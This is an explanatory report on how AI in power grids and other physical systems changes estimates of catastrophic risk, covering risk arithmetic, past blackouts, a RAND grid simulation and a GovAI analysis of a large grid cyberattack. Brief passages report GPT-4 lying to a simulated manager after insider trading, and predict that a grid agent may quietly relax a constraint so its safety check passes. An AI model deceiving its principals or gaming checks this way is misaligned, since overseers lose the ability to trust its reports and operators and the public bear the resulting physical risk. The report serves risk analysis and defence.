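# AI in power grids, military systems and biology: how physical connections change estimates of catastrophic risk

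## Why physical connections could raise the risk from AI

Most output from artificial intelligence (AI) systems appears on a screen, where a person decides whether to act on it, but some has a closer connection to the physical world. Operators of power grids use AI to spot failing equipment, armed forces use it to guide drones, and biologists use it to predict the structure of proteins. A wrong or malicious output in these fields can lead to a blackout, a mistaken attack or the release of a pathogen. Many researchers and advocacy groups have concluded that AI becomes more dangerous as it gains such connections. Others think dangerous plans tend to stall when they have to be carried out in the physical world.

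Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies write in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that predictive models typically run close to this equipment, among the sensors and local controllers. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically run on the business side of the company and may use data exported from the plant.

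### The argument and its opposite

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) set out a version of the general argument that later writers still cite. They quote an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create a new pathogen. They treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number, so an AI assistant that gave a hundred times as many people this ability would multiply the risk by a hundred. They also describe how an intruder in the computers that run a physical process could make parts overheat, or lock valves until the pressure causes an explosion.

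Hendrycks and colleagues' remaining worry is that the automated defences of rival states could react to one another and start a "flash war" too fast for anyone to stop. They compare this to the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. The stock market recovered quickly, but a city bombed in such a war would take much longer to rebuild.

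In *Catastrophic AI Scenarios*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Eisenpress (2024) uses the same crash to argue that AI in a complex system can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Eisenpress also warns of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system's harmful actions. As evidence, Eisenpress cites an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4, playing a stock trader in a simulation, traded on an insider tip and then lied about it to its simulated manager. The experiment provides evidence about deception but little about what such a system could do to a power station.

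Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on Perrow's Normal Accident Theory, which holds that minor faults in a complex, tightly coupled system can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part reaches the next with little slack in between. CISA likewise lists a higher risk of cascading failure among the possible effects of relying on AI for critical industrial decisions. In a cascading failure, one failure shifts load or demand onto other parts of a system and makes them fail in turn.

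The opposing claim is that physical work is slow, costly and easy to interrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a cyberattack that physically damages infrastructure takes great skill and effort, perhaps more than anyone but a state can manage. Their example, the Russian military's 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid, cut power to more than 200,000 people for several hours, which was serious but far from catastrophic. CISA notes that many plants run on older equipment without standard data formats, and that AI may be too slow for some control processes. Power grids already have telemetry, alarms and protection logic, as *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out, so monitoring and fallback are part of their design. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for AI agents in energy systems, reports that such agents remain rare in the sector and that the few prototypes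 run on simulators.

These objections are not equally strong. Rarity describes the present, and Zhang and colleagues wrote their framework for operators who are preparing to deploy. CISA tells operators to install failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, but that is a recommendation, and it doesn't show that any given plant has them. The same guidance warns that staff who lean on AI may lose the manual skills on which the fallback depends. Alarms may have a blind spot as well. Zhang and colleagues predict that an agent given a scheduling problem with no solution may relax one of the constraints, after which the safety check runs against the relaxed problem and finds nothing wrong. (Nobody has yet observed this on a working grid; they offer it as a prediction to test.)

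The strongest objection is that such attacks require state-level skill, but skill is also what AI seems best placed to supply. Much of the dispute is about the binding constraint, the requirement that can prevent an attack even when all the others are met. AI removes the obstacle if would-be attackers mostly lack knowledge, but better advice changes little if they lack a laboratory, money or access to the site. The binding constraint may differ between an attack on a turbine and one that uses a virus.

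### Advice, decision support and closed-loop control

"Connected" covers very different arrangements. With advice, a person asks an AI system a question and gets an answer, but the system has no link to any equipment. With decision support, the system reads live data from the operation and recommends an action, but a person decides what to do and does it. With closed-loop control, the system's output changes equipment directly, without a person approving each action.

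The three differ in authority, which doesn't depend on how intelligent a system is. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer services, ranks systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision, rather than by model size or fluency. The same rule applies to machinery, where a modest model that can open a valve has a closer connection than a much more capable model that can only describe the valve.

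Zhang and colleagues would choose the degree of connection based on how much information a decision needs, how irreversible an error would be and how long people have to react. For day-ahead plans, a person can review every output. For rescheduling within the day, a person approves the work at checkpoints. For voltage control and storage, which operate over seconds to minutes, a person sets limits and the agent works within them. They would keep agents out of the protection systems that react within milliseconds to seconds, because those need fixed behaviour that engineers can test beforehand. CISA is more cautious and advises operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

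Decision support can also turn into closed-loop control without anyone deciding that it should. A dispatcher who has fifteen minutes to review each recommendation, all day long, may start to approve them without reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, sorts the dangers by cause. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, sets out the three categories:

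- attacks using AI, in which someone uses AI to plan, improve or scale up a physical or cyber attack;
- attacks on AI systems, in which someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure so that it does harm;
- failures of AI in use, in which poor design or poor implementation makes a system malfunction with no attacker involved.

The Department of Energy lists compromise of the AI supply chain separately, according to Dark Reading's *Feds*, a trade-press article.

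An attacker can use AI against a target that has none. The attacker can get advice from a chatbot at home and attack a plant running decades-old software, because the plant's own operational technology (OT) provides the physical connection. A ban on AI in control rooms would therefore not prevent attacks using AI. Attacks on AI systems and failures of AI in use can arise only where an operator has brought AI into the operation. In those operations, a move to closed-loop control removes the person who might have caught the error.

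### Risk as a product of three numbers

CISA borrows its definition of risk from the US standards agency NIST: a combined measure of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences are. With the probability split into two parts, this becomes

*risk per year = attempts or exposures per year × probability that each leads to harm × size of the harm*

Attempts belong to attacks. Exposures belong to accidents, and count the occasions on which a system could go wrong.

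In an invented country, waterworks face 50 attempted break-ins to their control systems a year. One attempt in a thousand causes physical damage, and the damage averages $20 million. The baseline risk, meaning the expected harm without the AI capability in question, is therefore $1 million a year. The table shows the effect of changing the factors one at a time and then together.

| Invented case | Attempts per year | Probability of harm per attempt | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
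|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 0.001 | $20 million | $1 million |
| AI brings in more attackers | 200 | 0.001 | $20 million | $4 million |
| AI makes attackers more skilful | 50 | 0.003 | $20 million | $3 million |
| Ten waterworks share one AI controller, so one break-in damages all ten | 50 | 0.001 | $200 million | $10 million |
| All three changes at once | 200 | 0.003 | $200 million | $120 million |
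| AI monitoring catches intrusions early | 50 | 0.0005 | $10 million | $0.25 million |
| More attackers, but also AI monitoring | 200 | 0.0005 | $10 million | $1 million |

Because the factors multiply, three moderate changes raise the risk 120-fold. The last row has four times as many attacks as the baseline but the same risk, so anyone who counted only attacks would wrongly conclude that the risk had risen. The row with more attackers is based on the assumption that the newcomers succeed as often as the original attackers. If the 150 extra attempts succeed only a fifth as often as the original 50, expected harm rises to $1.6 million instead of $4 million. An increase in the number of people who can try therefore doesn't necessarily cause a proportional increase in harm. This matters for measuring uplift, the increase in a person's or group's ability to do something that comes from using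 AI.

An AI controller that makes a decision every fifteen minutes makes 35,040 a year. If one decision in a million causes serious harm by accident, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 3.4 percent. A human reviewer who catches nine errors in ten lowers that chance to about 0.35 percent, but it stays at 3.4 percent if the reviewer approves everything unread.

Real figures for these factors are scarce. In 2024, the federal agencies responsible for US critical infrastructure filed 17 assessments of AI risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that none measured both the probability and the size of the harm, and only one identified probabilities at all. The agencies had 90 days for the work, and the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not cover everything they needed. GAO asked DHS to fix the guidance. In February 2026, GAO still listed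 that recommendation as open, with completion expected in March 2027.

### Where the estimates come from

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. An organiser writes a question precise enough that people could later agree whether the event happened, collects the answers, often lets participants read one another's reasons and revise, and reports a summary figure. Some studies also recruit superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their record of accurate predictions. The method can be used where no data exist, but then nobody can check the answers against a record of similar events. The reported figure also depends on how the answers are summarised. If six of eleven experts say 0.1 percent and the other five say 20 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 9 percent.

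A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if a stated condition holds, such as an AI reaching a certain test score. Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 2 percent if AI passes the test and 0.5 percent if it doesn't, and thinks a pass is 40 percent likely. The overall forecast is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.1 percent, so a headline that gives the 2 percent figure without its condition overstates the risk. AI may also not be the cause of the 1.5-point gap between the two conditional forecasts, because a world in which AI passes a hard biology test may also have cheaper laboratory equipment.

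Step-by-step attack models break an event into stages that must all succeed, then multiply the probabilities of each stage given the ones before it. Chin maps such pathways from a hazard (such as a model with biological capabilities) through an event (someone releases an agent) to the consequence (mass casualties), but doesn't assign probabilities. When analysts do assign them, small disagreements about each stage compound. Five stages at 50 percent each give an overall probability of about 3 percent, while five at 70 percent give about 17 percent. A simple chain also underestimates the risk if the attacker can retry a failed stage or find a way around it. These models suit attacks better than accidents in tightly coupled systems, where causes feed back on one another.

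Historical comparison uses past events to estimate risk. Chin compares each AI risk with a precedent. Analysts can estimate the probability of common events by counting them, but for catastrophes the count is often zero. Even thirty years without an event are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly probability of nearly 10 percent. The record also comes mostly from before the AI capability in question existed, so it is more useful for estimating the baseline risk than for estimating how much AI changes it.

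Scenario analysis means following one plausible story to its end. In a scenario by Hendrycks and colleagues, rival militaries fear a surprise attack and gradually hand retaliation over to AI, until one system malfunctions, detects an attack that never happened and fires, and the other side's system fires back. The scenario comes with no probability, and readers can easily overestimate how likely it is, because added detail makes a story more vivid even though it makes it less likely. The scenario is useful for finding where a person or a rule could have stopped the sequence. Eisenpress acknowledges that the scenarios on the Future of Life Institute's page are not necessarily the most likely ones.

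### Thresholds and time spans

Two experts who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent may still disagree, because one may mean $1 billion in damage by 2100 and the other a million deaths by 2030.

The catastrophe threshold is the level of harm that a source counts as catastrophic. Chin gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples. Other forecasts have used $100 billion in damage for an attack on the US grid and 100,000 deaths for an epidemic. In a common rough model of disasters, the probability of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −*α*. Raising the threshold from $1 billion to $100 billion then divides the probability by 100 if *α* is 1, or by 10 if *α* is 0.5. The same view of the risk could therefore produce an estimate of 5 percent for the lower threshold and 0.05 or 0.5 percent for the higher one, depending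 on *α*. Expected harm doesn't distinguish frequent smaller losses from rare larger ones, because $1 million a year could mean a $20 million accident every 20 years or a $200 billion disaster every 200,000 years.

Risk also accumulates over time. A constant risk of 1 percent a year, independent from one year to the next, comes to 9.6 percent over ten years and 26 percent over thirty. The risk from AI is unlikely to be constant, because capabilities, defences and the number of connected systems are all changing. Even a correct yearly figure for 2026 would therefore be a poor guide to the total by 2050.

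## AI in grid operation: the 2003 blackout and a RAND simulation

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current falls when demand exceeds generation, because the generators slow down slightly, and rises when generation exceeds demand. North American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz), and a drop of only 0.2 Hz is a major event, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report on AI in electricity transmission and distribution. Automatic controls at power stations correct small deviations within seconds, while control room operators adjust generation over minutes and hours.

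Failures cascade because when a line is lost, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines. Suppose three parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts (MW), and each carries 80. If protective equipment disconnects, or "trips", one line, the other two have to carry 120 MW each, so they overheat and trip too. If each line had started at 60 MW, the other two would carry 90 MW each and stay in service. The three lines can withstand the loss of one only if each starts at no more than about 67 MW, because two lines can carry 200 MW in total. Grid operators therefore try to keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single line or power station.

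Even at 80 MW per line, the first failure doesn't have to lead to a blackout. An overloaded line often takes minutes to overheat. In that time, an operator can bring the two remaining lines back to 100 MW each by cutting 40 MW of demand, but only if they know that the first line has tripped.

### The 2003 Northeast blackout

On August 14, 2003, computers at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, began to fail at 14:14 without its operators knowing, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Between 15:05 and 15:57, three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines failed. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* explains that the lines had short-circuited against trees that FirstEnergy had not trimmed. The smaller 138-kilovolt network began to collapse at 15:39. At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line tripped, which cut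 the 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the east and overloaded lines in neighbouring areas. About six minutes later, the Northeast had broken up into separate electrical islands.

The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Canada lost 18.9 million working hours. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The highest estimate is a tenth of the $100 billion in damage that some forecasters use as the threshold for calling an attack on the grid a catastrophe.

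AI played no part in the 2003 blackout. A conventional alarm program failed, and the bug was somewhere in four million lines of C code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). IT World Canada reported that investigators also found no evidence of sabotage.

It is less clear how much the software mattered. The investigators' interim report said that the software failure "may have contributed significantly", but the final report put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, refused to count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause at all, on the grounds that the real causes were the decisions and omissions of people and organisations.

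NERC's position makes sense for assigning responsibility, but the alarm failure still matters for judging what software can do to a grid. Nearly two hours passed between the first computer failure and the loss of Sammis-Star, which was enough time to act. But the operators didn't know their alarm system had failed, and CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* quotes the investigators' finding that they "remained unaware that their electrical system condition was beginning to degrade". The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force sorted the causes into four groups. One was inadequate tree trimming, and the other three concerned what people knew: inadequate understanding of the system, inadequate awareness of its current state, and inadequate diagnostic support from the regional coordinators.

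An AI monitor could also fail without operators noticing. Stewart and colleagues warn that operators who rely on AI may make fewer manual checks, so a fault goes undetected until it becomes critical. They recommend a separate "watchdog" program that monitors the AI and raises an alert when something looks wrong. FirstEnergy had needed a similar program for its ordinary alarm software.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

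The blackout in continental Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 developed much faster than the 2003 blackout. Its physical cause was excessive voltage in Spain, rather than lines carrying too much power, as in Ohio. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in more than 20 years.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines tend to raise it. Before the collapse, the Spanish and French operators had damped a series of oscillations on the grid. The measures they used also reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose.

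ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes several reasons why nothing held the voltage down:

- Many renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between reactive and active power, so they did not respond to the voltage.
- Some conventional generators departed from their reactive-power targets, and the rules attached no economic consequence to this.
- Operators had to switch shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) by hand. They had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and by 12:32 only about 58 percent of the capacity was in use.
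- Spain let its 400-kilovolt network run as high as 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected themselves.

At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation tripped in Granada. Another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. With each loss, the grid had less equipment to absorb reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first trip, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The three trips came to 2,010 MW, or about 8 percent of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain lost, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Automatic systems in both countries cut off customers to save the grid, but this reduced the load on the lines, which pushes voltage up further.

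None of the causes that the panel identified involves AI. The remedies don't require it either, and ENTSO-E describes them as solutions that operators can already deploy. The blackout is still relevant to human oversight. At FirstEnergy, an informed operator would have had nearly two hours to step in, but nobody can review and approve an action when the whole collapse takes 24 seconds. At that speed, safety depends on what engineers have already built into the automatic controls.

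Small devices also contributed. One inverter company reported that household solar installations had tripped, and the panel estimated a wider loss among generators under 1 MW. Many small devices with the same settings can act like one large one. Stewart and colleagues list a similar operational risk for AI, in which AI systems all respond in the same way at the same time and destabilise the frequency or voltage.

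### The RAND simulation

Neither blackout shows what would happen if many companies on the same grid adopted AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to study this. It is a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

The simulation is a game with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce and try to keep their costs down. Load aggregators, which buy power on behalf of groups of customers, decide how much demand to serve and earn revenue from it. Every player also pays a penalty when load and generation differ:

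*payoff = own revenue or cost − λ × |total load + line losses − total generation|*

Here *λ* is a number large enough that every player has to take the mismatch into account. As an invented example, suppose load and losses exceed generation by 10 MW and *λ* is 10 points per MW. Every player then loses 100 points. A generator that spends 30 points to produce the missing 10 MW removes the penalty and is 70 points better off, so self-interest gives it a reason to balance the grid. The researchers measured the welfare of the whole system as all revenues minus all costs, with the mismatch penalty subtracted once.

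At each step, the program picks one operator at random to change its decision, unless a communication fault has cut that operator off. The operator usually chooses a good action, but not always. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(*T* × payoff), so if one action's payoff is 2 points higher than another's, the operator is about 7 times as likely to choose it when *T* is 1, and about 400 times as likely when *T* is 3.

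Tapia and colleagues gave some operators AI, which they represented as four separate advantages.

| AI capability | How the model represents it | Result as more operators adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | The operator considers every possible action, while others consider only actions close to their current one | More runs fall into a poor state |
| Faster decisions | The program picks the operator more often | The system settles at a stable level |
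| More reliable communications | Faults cut the operator off half as often | The system settles at a stable level |
| Better selection | The operator has a higher *T*, so it picks the best action more often | The system settles at a stable level |

They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each arrangement, with between one and twelve AI adopters of each kind. Under the wider-choice setting, one AI generator and one AI aggregator brought the system slowly towards its best state, where welfare is close to zero on the model's scale. With three of each, the system got there sooner and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, it got there sooner still, but a growing number of runs then dropped towards a welfare level of about −4.5 million. In the researchers' version of the original model, no run that reached that level recovered.

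The drop begins with a rare bad decision. An operator with AI can choose any action, so it can also make a very large mistake, which the next operator may be unable to repair. That next operator may be a generator when only an aggregator can fix the problem, may have reached its own limits, or may make its own mistake. Operators without AI can make only small changes at a time, so their mistakes are small and others can easily compensate. In the simulation, they acted as a buffer for the whole grid.

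Tapia and colleagues conclude that AI systems like those in their model could undermine a grid under three conditions:

- nothing constrains the actions that the AI systems can take;
- a significant share of operators use them;
- inefficient decisions have some chance of occurring.

They propose restricting the AI's range of actions, keeping people in oversight or using AI in less critical positions. But when they confined the AI operators to nearby actions, the system stabilized at about −970,000, which is far better than −4.5 million, though much worse than the roughly −15,000 it reached with only a few unrestricted AI operators.

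The model's "AI" is an operator with a longer list of options. In the original version every operator can consider every action, and when Tapia and colleagues rebuilt the model without distinguishing AI from human operators, runs fell into the same poor state. The cause is therefore large, unconstrained moves combined with occasional mistakes, so people with the same freedom would also have caused the trouble, and an AI system that moved in small steps would not have.

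Later summaries describe this less accurately. In a plain-language article, RAND says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of AI users' unexpected moves, although the model doesn't represent understanding or confusion. Stewart and colleagues cite the same work as a warning about mixing operators with and without AI, but the simulated grid did best with a mixture in which a minority used AI.

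The paper is weak evidence about blackouts. Its model has no lines that overload or substations that fail, so it can't produce a cascade, and a poor state means low welfare rather than a blackout. The researchers reproduced the original model only in part, finding a high-welfare state that the original work had not reported. They also tested only one decision rule and expect that others might do better. The model has no central operator to coordinate the players, though Tapia and colleagues note that one might be able to recover the losses.

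The first condition does have a parallel on a real grid. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout found that some generators had no limit on how fast they could change their output, and that these changes altered the voltage about as abruptly as switching a piece of equipment on or off. Grid rules can limit the size and speed of such changes, whether a person, a simple program or an AI system orders them.

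### Where utilities use AI

Most AI on the grid detects, forecasts or advises. Utilities use it to spot wildfire risk near power lines, predict demand and wind output, and work out which transformers are likely to fail in a heat wave. Stewart and colleagues surveyed these uses in September 2025. They describe a pilot at the California grid operator in which an AI assistant reads outage reports and matches them with live data, while staff make the decision. The Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator, planned winter trials of AI for studying how new power stations would affect the grid. It hopes to cut the time these studies take, now 18 to 27 months, by up to 80 percent.

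Closed-loop control exists too, mostly on local networks. Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to predict transformer failures, and its system can reroute power and isolate faults automatically. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. The average of about 90 minutes per outage suggests local faults, though the number of prevented outages is hard to verify because they can't be observed. Itron, a meter manufacturer, is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid. Possible uses include local voltage control.

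On the customer's side, AI already adjusts heating and cooling in some commercial buildings. RAND researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe and found that this use of AI more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. AI that moves demand to cheaper hours also improved reserves but had little effect on prices, and AI control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing.

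### Comparing the harm from using AI with the harm from going without

Stewart and colleagues ranked grid uses of AI by how much harm would follow if someone attacked or corrupted the system. Their criteria included the size and length of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment and cost. They also ranked uses by the harm that would come from not using AI for them. Three uses appear in both rankings under similar names.

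| Use of AI | Harm if the AI is compromised | Harm from not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

Autonomous control, in which AI changes protection settings and reacts to the grid in real time, ranks worst of the three uses. False frequency data could make the AI split the grid or reconnect a line when it shouldn't. This is also the only use for which a compromised system clearly ranks as more harmful than having no AI. For fault finding, not using AI also carries serious risk, because crews take longer to restore power and a fallen line may start a wildfire before anyone notices it.

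The rankings are expert judgements of severity without probabilities, so they can't show that autonomous control has the highest expected harm. Stewart and colleagues caution that the same use could rank differently at another utility. Some of their ratings are also hard to follow. For example, they rate the harm from going without predictive maintenance as low, but warn that its absence could lead to catastrophic equipment failures.

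Grids may be becoming too complex for people to manage unaided, and much of the case for adopting AI rests on this claim. But the alternative to AI is often conventional automation. In Spain, reactors that switched on automatically according to a fixed voltage rule would have removed the delay from manual switching, and engineers could have tested that rule in advance.

### Official guidance

The main official guidance on AI in operational technology is a set of principles CISA published in 2025. CISA asks operators to understand the technology, decide whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and maintain human oversight and failsafes. Stewart and colleagues write that no widespread regulation yet covers AI in the US electricity sector, and that existing reliability standards don't fully address AI-specific risks. RAND researchers would go beyond voluntary guidance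 and require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system.

Stewart and colleagues suggest moving from advice to closed-loop control in three stages. A new system first runs alongside human operators for some months without acting. People then approve each of its actions. It acts alone only after it has met a clear standard, such as 99 percent correct recommendations, and even then operators keep an off-switch and a conventional backup.

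That would be far too lenient for a critical function. A controller that decides every fifteen minutes and is wrong 1 percent of the time makes about 350 errors a year. Even a three-month trial with no serious errors in 8,760 decisions is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with about twelve serious errors a year. The trial may also not include a heat wave or major line failure. A simple independent check that blocks any action outside safe limits would protect the grid in conditions the trial never covered, provided that the AI can't alter those limits.

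### When data centres disconnect

AI can also disturb a grid without controlling any part of it, because the data centres that run AI are very large loads. Stewart and colleagues point out that their demand depends on the computing work rather than the weather or the time of day, so the usual forecasts don't capture it well. If that demand suddenly drops, the grid has too much generation, and frequency and voltage rise.

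This happened in northern Virginia on July 10, 2024, according to a NERC incident review from January 2025. A fault on a 230-kilovolt line caused a series of brief voltage dips. Data centres have backup systems that protect their computers from such dips. Some of these systems count the dips and, after several in quick succession, switch to the building's own power supply until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand. About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid almost at once, and operators had to bring the voltage back down.

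No blackout followed. The grid covering most of eastern North America is large enough to absorb a surplus of that size, but the margin shrinks as more data centres with similar protection settings cluster in one region. NERC did not attribute the lost demand specifically to AI, and any large group of data centres could have done the same. Human approval of AI decisions would not prevent this kind of disconnection. Remedies include equipment that tolerates brief voltage dips and rules on how much demand may disconnect or return at once.

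## A cyberattack on the US power grid causing $100 billion in damage

The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 were accidents, but an attacker could choose the moment and the targets, then try to stop engineers from restoring power. Matthew van der Merwe examines how AI might contribute to such an attack in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He sets the threshold for catastrophe at $100 billion in economic damage. He thinks some states may already be able to carry out an attack on that scale, but that the scenario is a poor guide to when an AI model needs costly extra safeguards.

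### How large the blackout would have to be

GovAI estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 700 million person-days without power, at an average cost of about $143 each.

Two other figures suggest that this is about right. The 2003 blackout cost the US $4 billion to $10 billion, or $80 to $200 per person-day in 2003 prices if the 50 million people in the area went without power for a day on average. More recently, the security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group estimated that an attack affecting 100,000 customers would cause nearly $39 million in damage a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. At that rate, with 2 to 2.5 people per customer (usually a household or business), GovAI's blackout would cost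 $109 billion to $137 billion.

These checks are rough because losses don't rise strictly in proportion to the length of an outage. A factory can make up one lost day of production more easily than seven, and a hospital's backup generators eventually run out of fuel.

An attack on a single city would cause far less than $100 billion in damage. For a hypothetical attack on London, UK Construction Media reports a study's estimates as daily losses, ranging from £20.6 million for four substations to £111.4 million in the largest case. Even at the higher rate, the disruption would have to last nearly two years to cause $100 billion in losses.

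GovAI describes its scenario as four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The best-known such attack, in Ukraine in 2015, cut power to 225,000 people for up to about six hours, which is at most 56,250 person-days. The $100 billion blackout would be about 12,000 times as large, or about 25,000 times if the average outage in Ukraine lasted three hours. GovAI's claim holds either way, though much of the gap comes from the length of the outage, since the scenario affects only about 440 times as many people.

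### What earlier attacks achieved

The Ukrainian utilities restored power in 2015 by sending crews to operate the switches by hand. In December 2016, attackers used specialised malware to black out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The malware included a component meant to leave equipment unprotected while crews restored power, but programming mistakes stopped it from working.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that analysts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months and went on enriching uranium. Stuxnet shows that software alone can cause physical damage, but its makers were states that had studied one particular plant closely, and the same code would not have damaged a power station with different equipment.

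In the most recent case, hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* summarises the original report in The Telegraph. Britain's energy department confirmed "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" and said that the wider energy system was never at risk, according to World Israel News' *Iranian hackers shut down UK power plant for days* (2026). The link to Iran is less certain, as Britain had not formally attributed the attack and nobody had published technical details of the intrusion, according to Arutz Sheva's Hebrew report *האקרים המזוהים עם איראן השביתו תחנת כוח בבריטניה לארבעה ימים*.

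None of these accounts mentions AI, so the incident isn't evidence of AI uplift. It also caused no known loss of power to customers, and a government source told The Telegraph that the site was "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". But the plant took four days to get running again, far longer than the outages in Ukraine lasted.

At about the same time, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota within two days, according to World Israel News, and utilities in other states had similar trouble. Some had to switch to manual control. Ynetnews mentions flooding, drops in water pressure and advice to boil drinking water. Attackers can evidently reach dozens of small facilities in a short time. But those attacks did nothing close to $100 billion in damage, so reaching enough targets can't be the only difficulty in causing that much.

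### Why coordination is the binding constraint

GovAI considers two ways to cause a week-long blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could set off a cascading failure and then sustain it.

Power usually comes back quickly after a cascading failure, because protective devices disconnect equipment before it overheats, leaving most of the grid intact. Spain and Portugal had largely restored supply by the morning after the 2025 blackout. An attacker who relied on a cascade would therefore have to keep interfering while thousands of engineers worked to restore power. Physical damage would last longer, because manufacturers build large transformers to order and take months to deliver them. But the attacker would have to defeat the protections designed to prevent that damage, and do so at many sites, since grids keep reserve generation for when a few machines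 fail.

GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either path and concluded that the main constraint is probably the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The US grid has more than 7,300 power plants and over 600,000 miles of high-voltage lines, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. Thousands of utilities with different equipment and staff run it.

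The number of targets strongly affects an attacker's chance of success. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attacker has to disable 50 sites at once and each attempt works 90 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, all 50 succeed only about 0.5 percent of the time. If the attacker prepares 80 sites instead, at least 50 attempts succeed about 94 percent of the time, even if each one works only 70 percent of the time. But the attacker then has to stay hidden at all 80 sites. If defenders have an independent 2 percent chance of finding the intruder at each site, they have about an 80 percent chance of finding the intruder somewhere.

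When one utility discovers an intruder, the discovery helps other utilities only if they hear about it in time. In 2017 the Council on Foreign Relations judged that efforts to use one company's detection to block an intruder across the industry were still at an early stage. It also thought security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary.

The example assumes that the sites are independent, which favors the defender. Utilities buy control equipment from the same manufacturers, so one flaw may exist at many sites. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argues that solar panels and batteries spread across the country can make the grid more resilient, because an adversary would have to disrupt far more targets to black it out. It also notes that energy aggregators now control many of these devices from one place, increasingly using AI. If an attacker can reach a thousand batteries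 through one aggregator, disrupting them is closer to attacking one target than a thousand.

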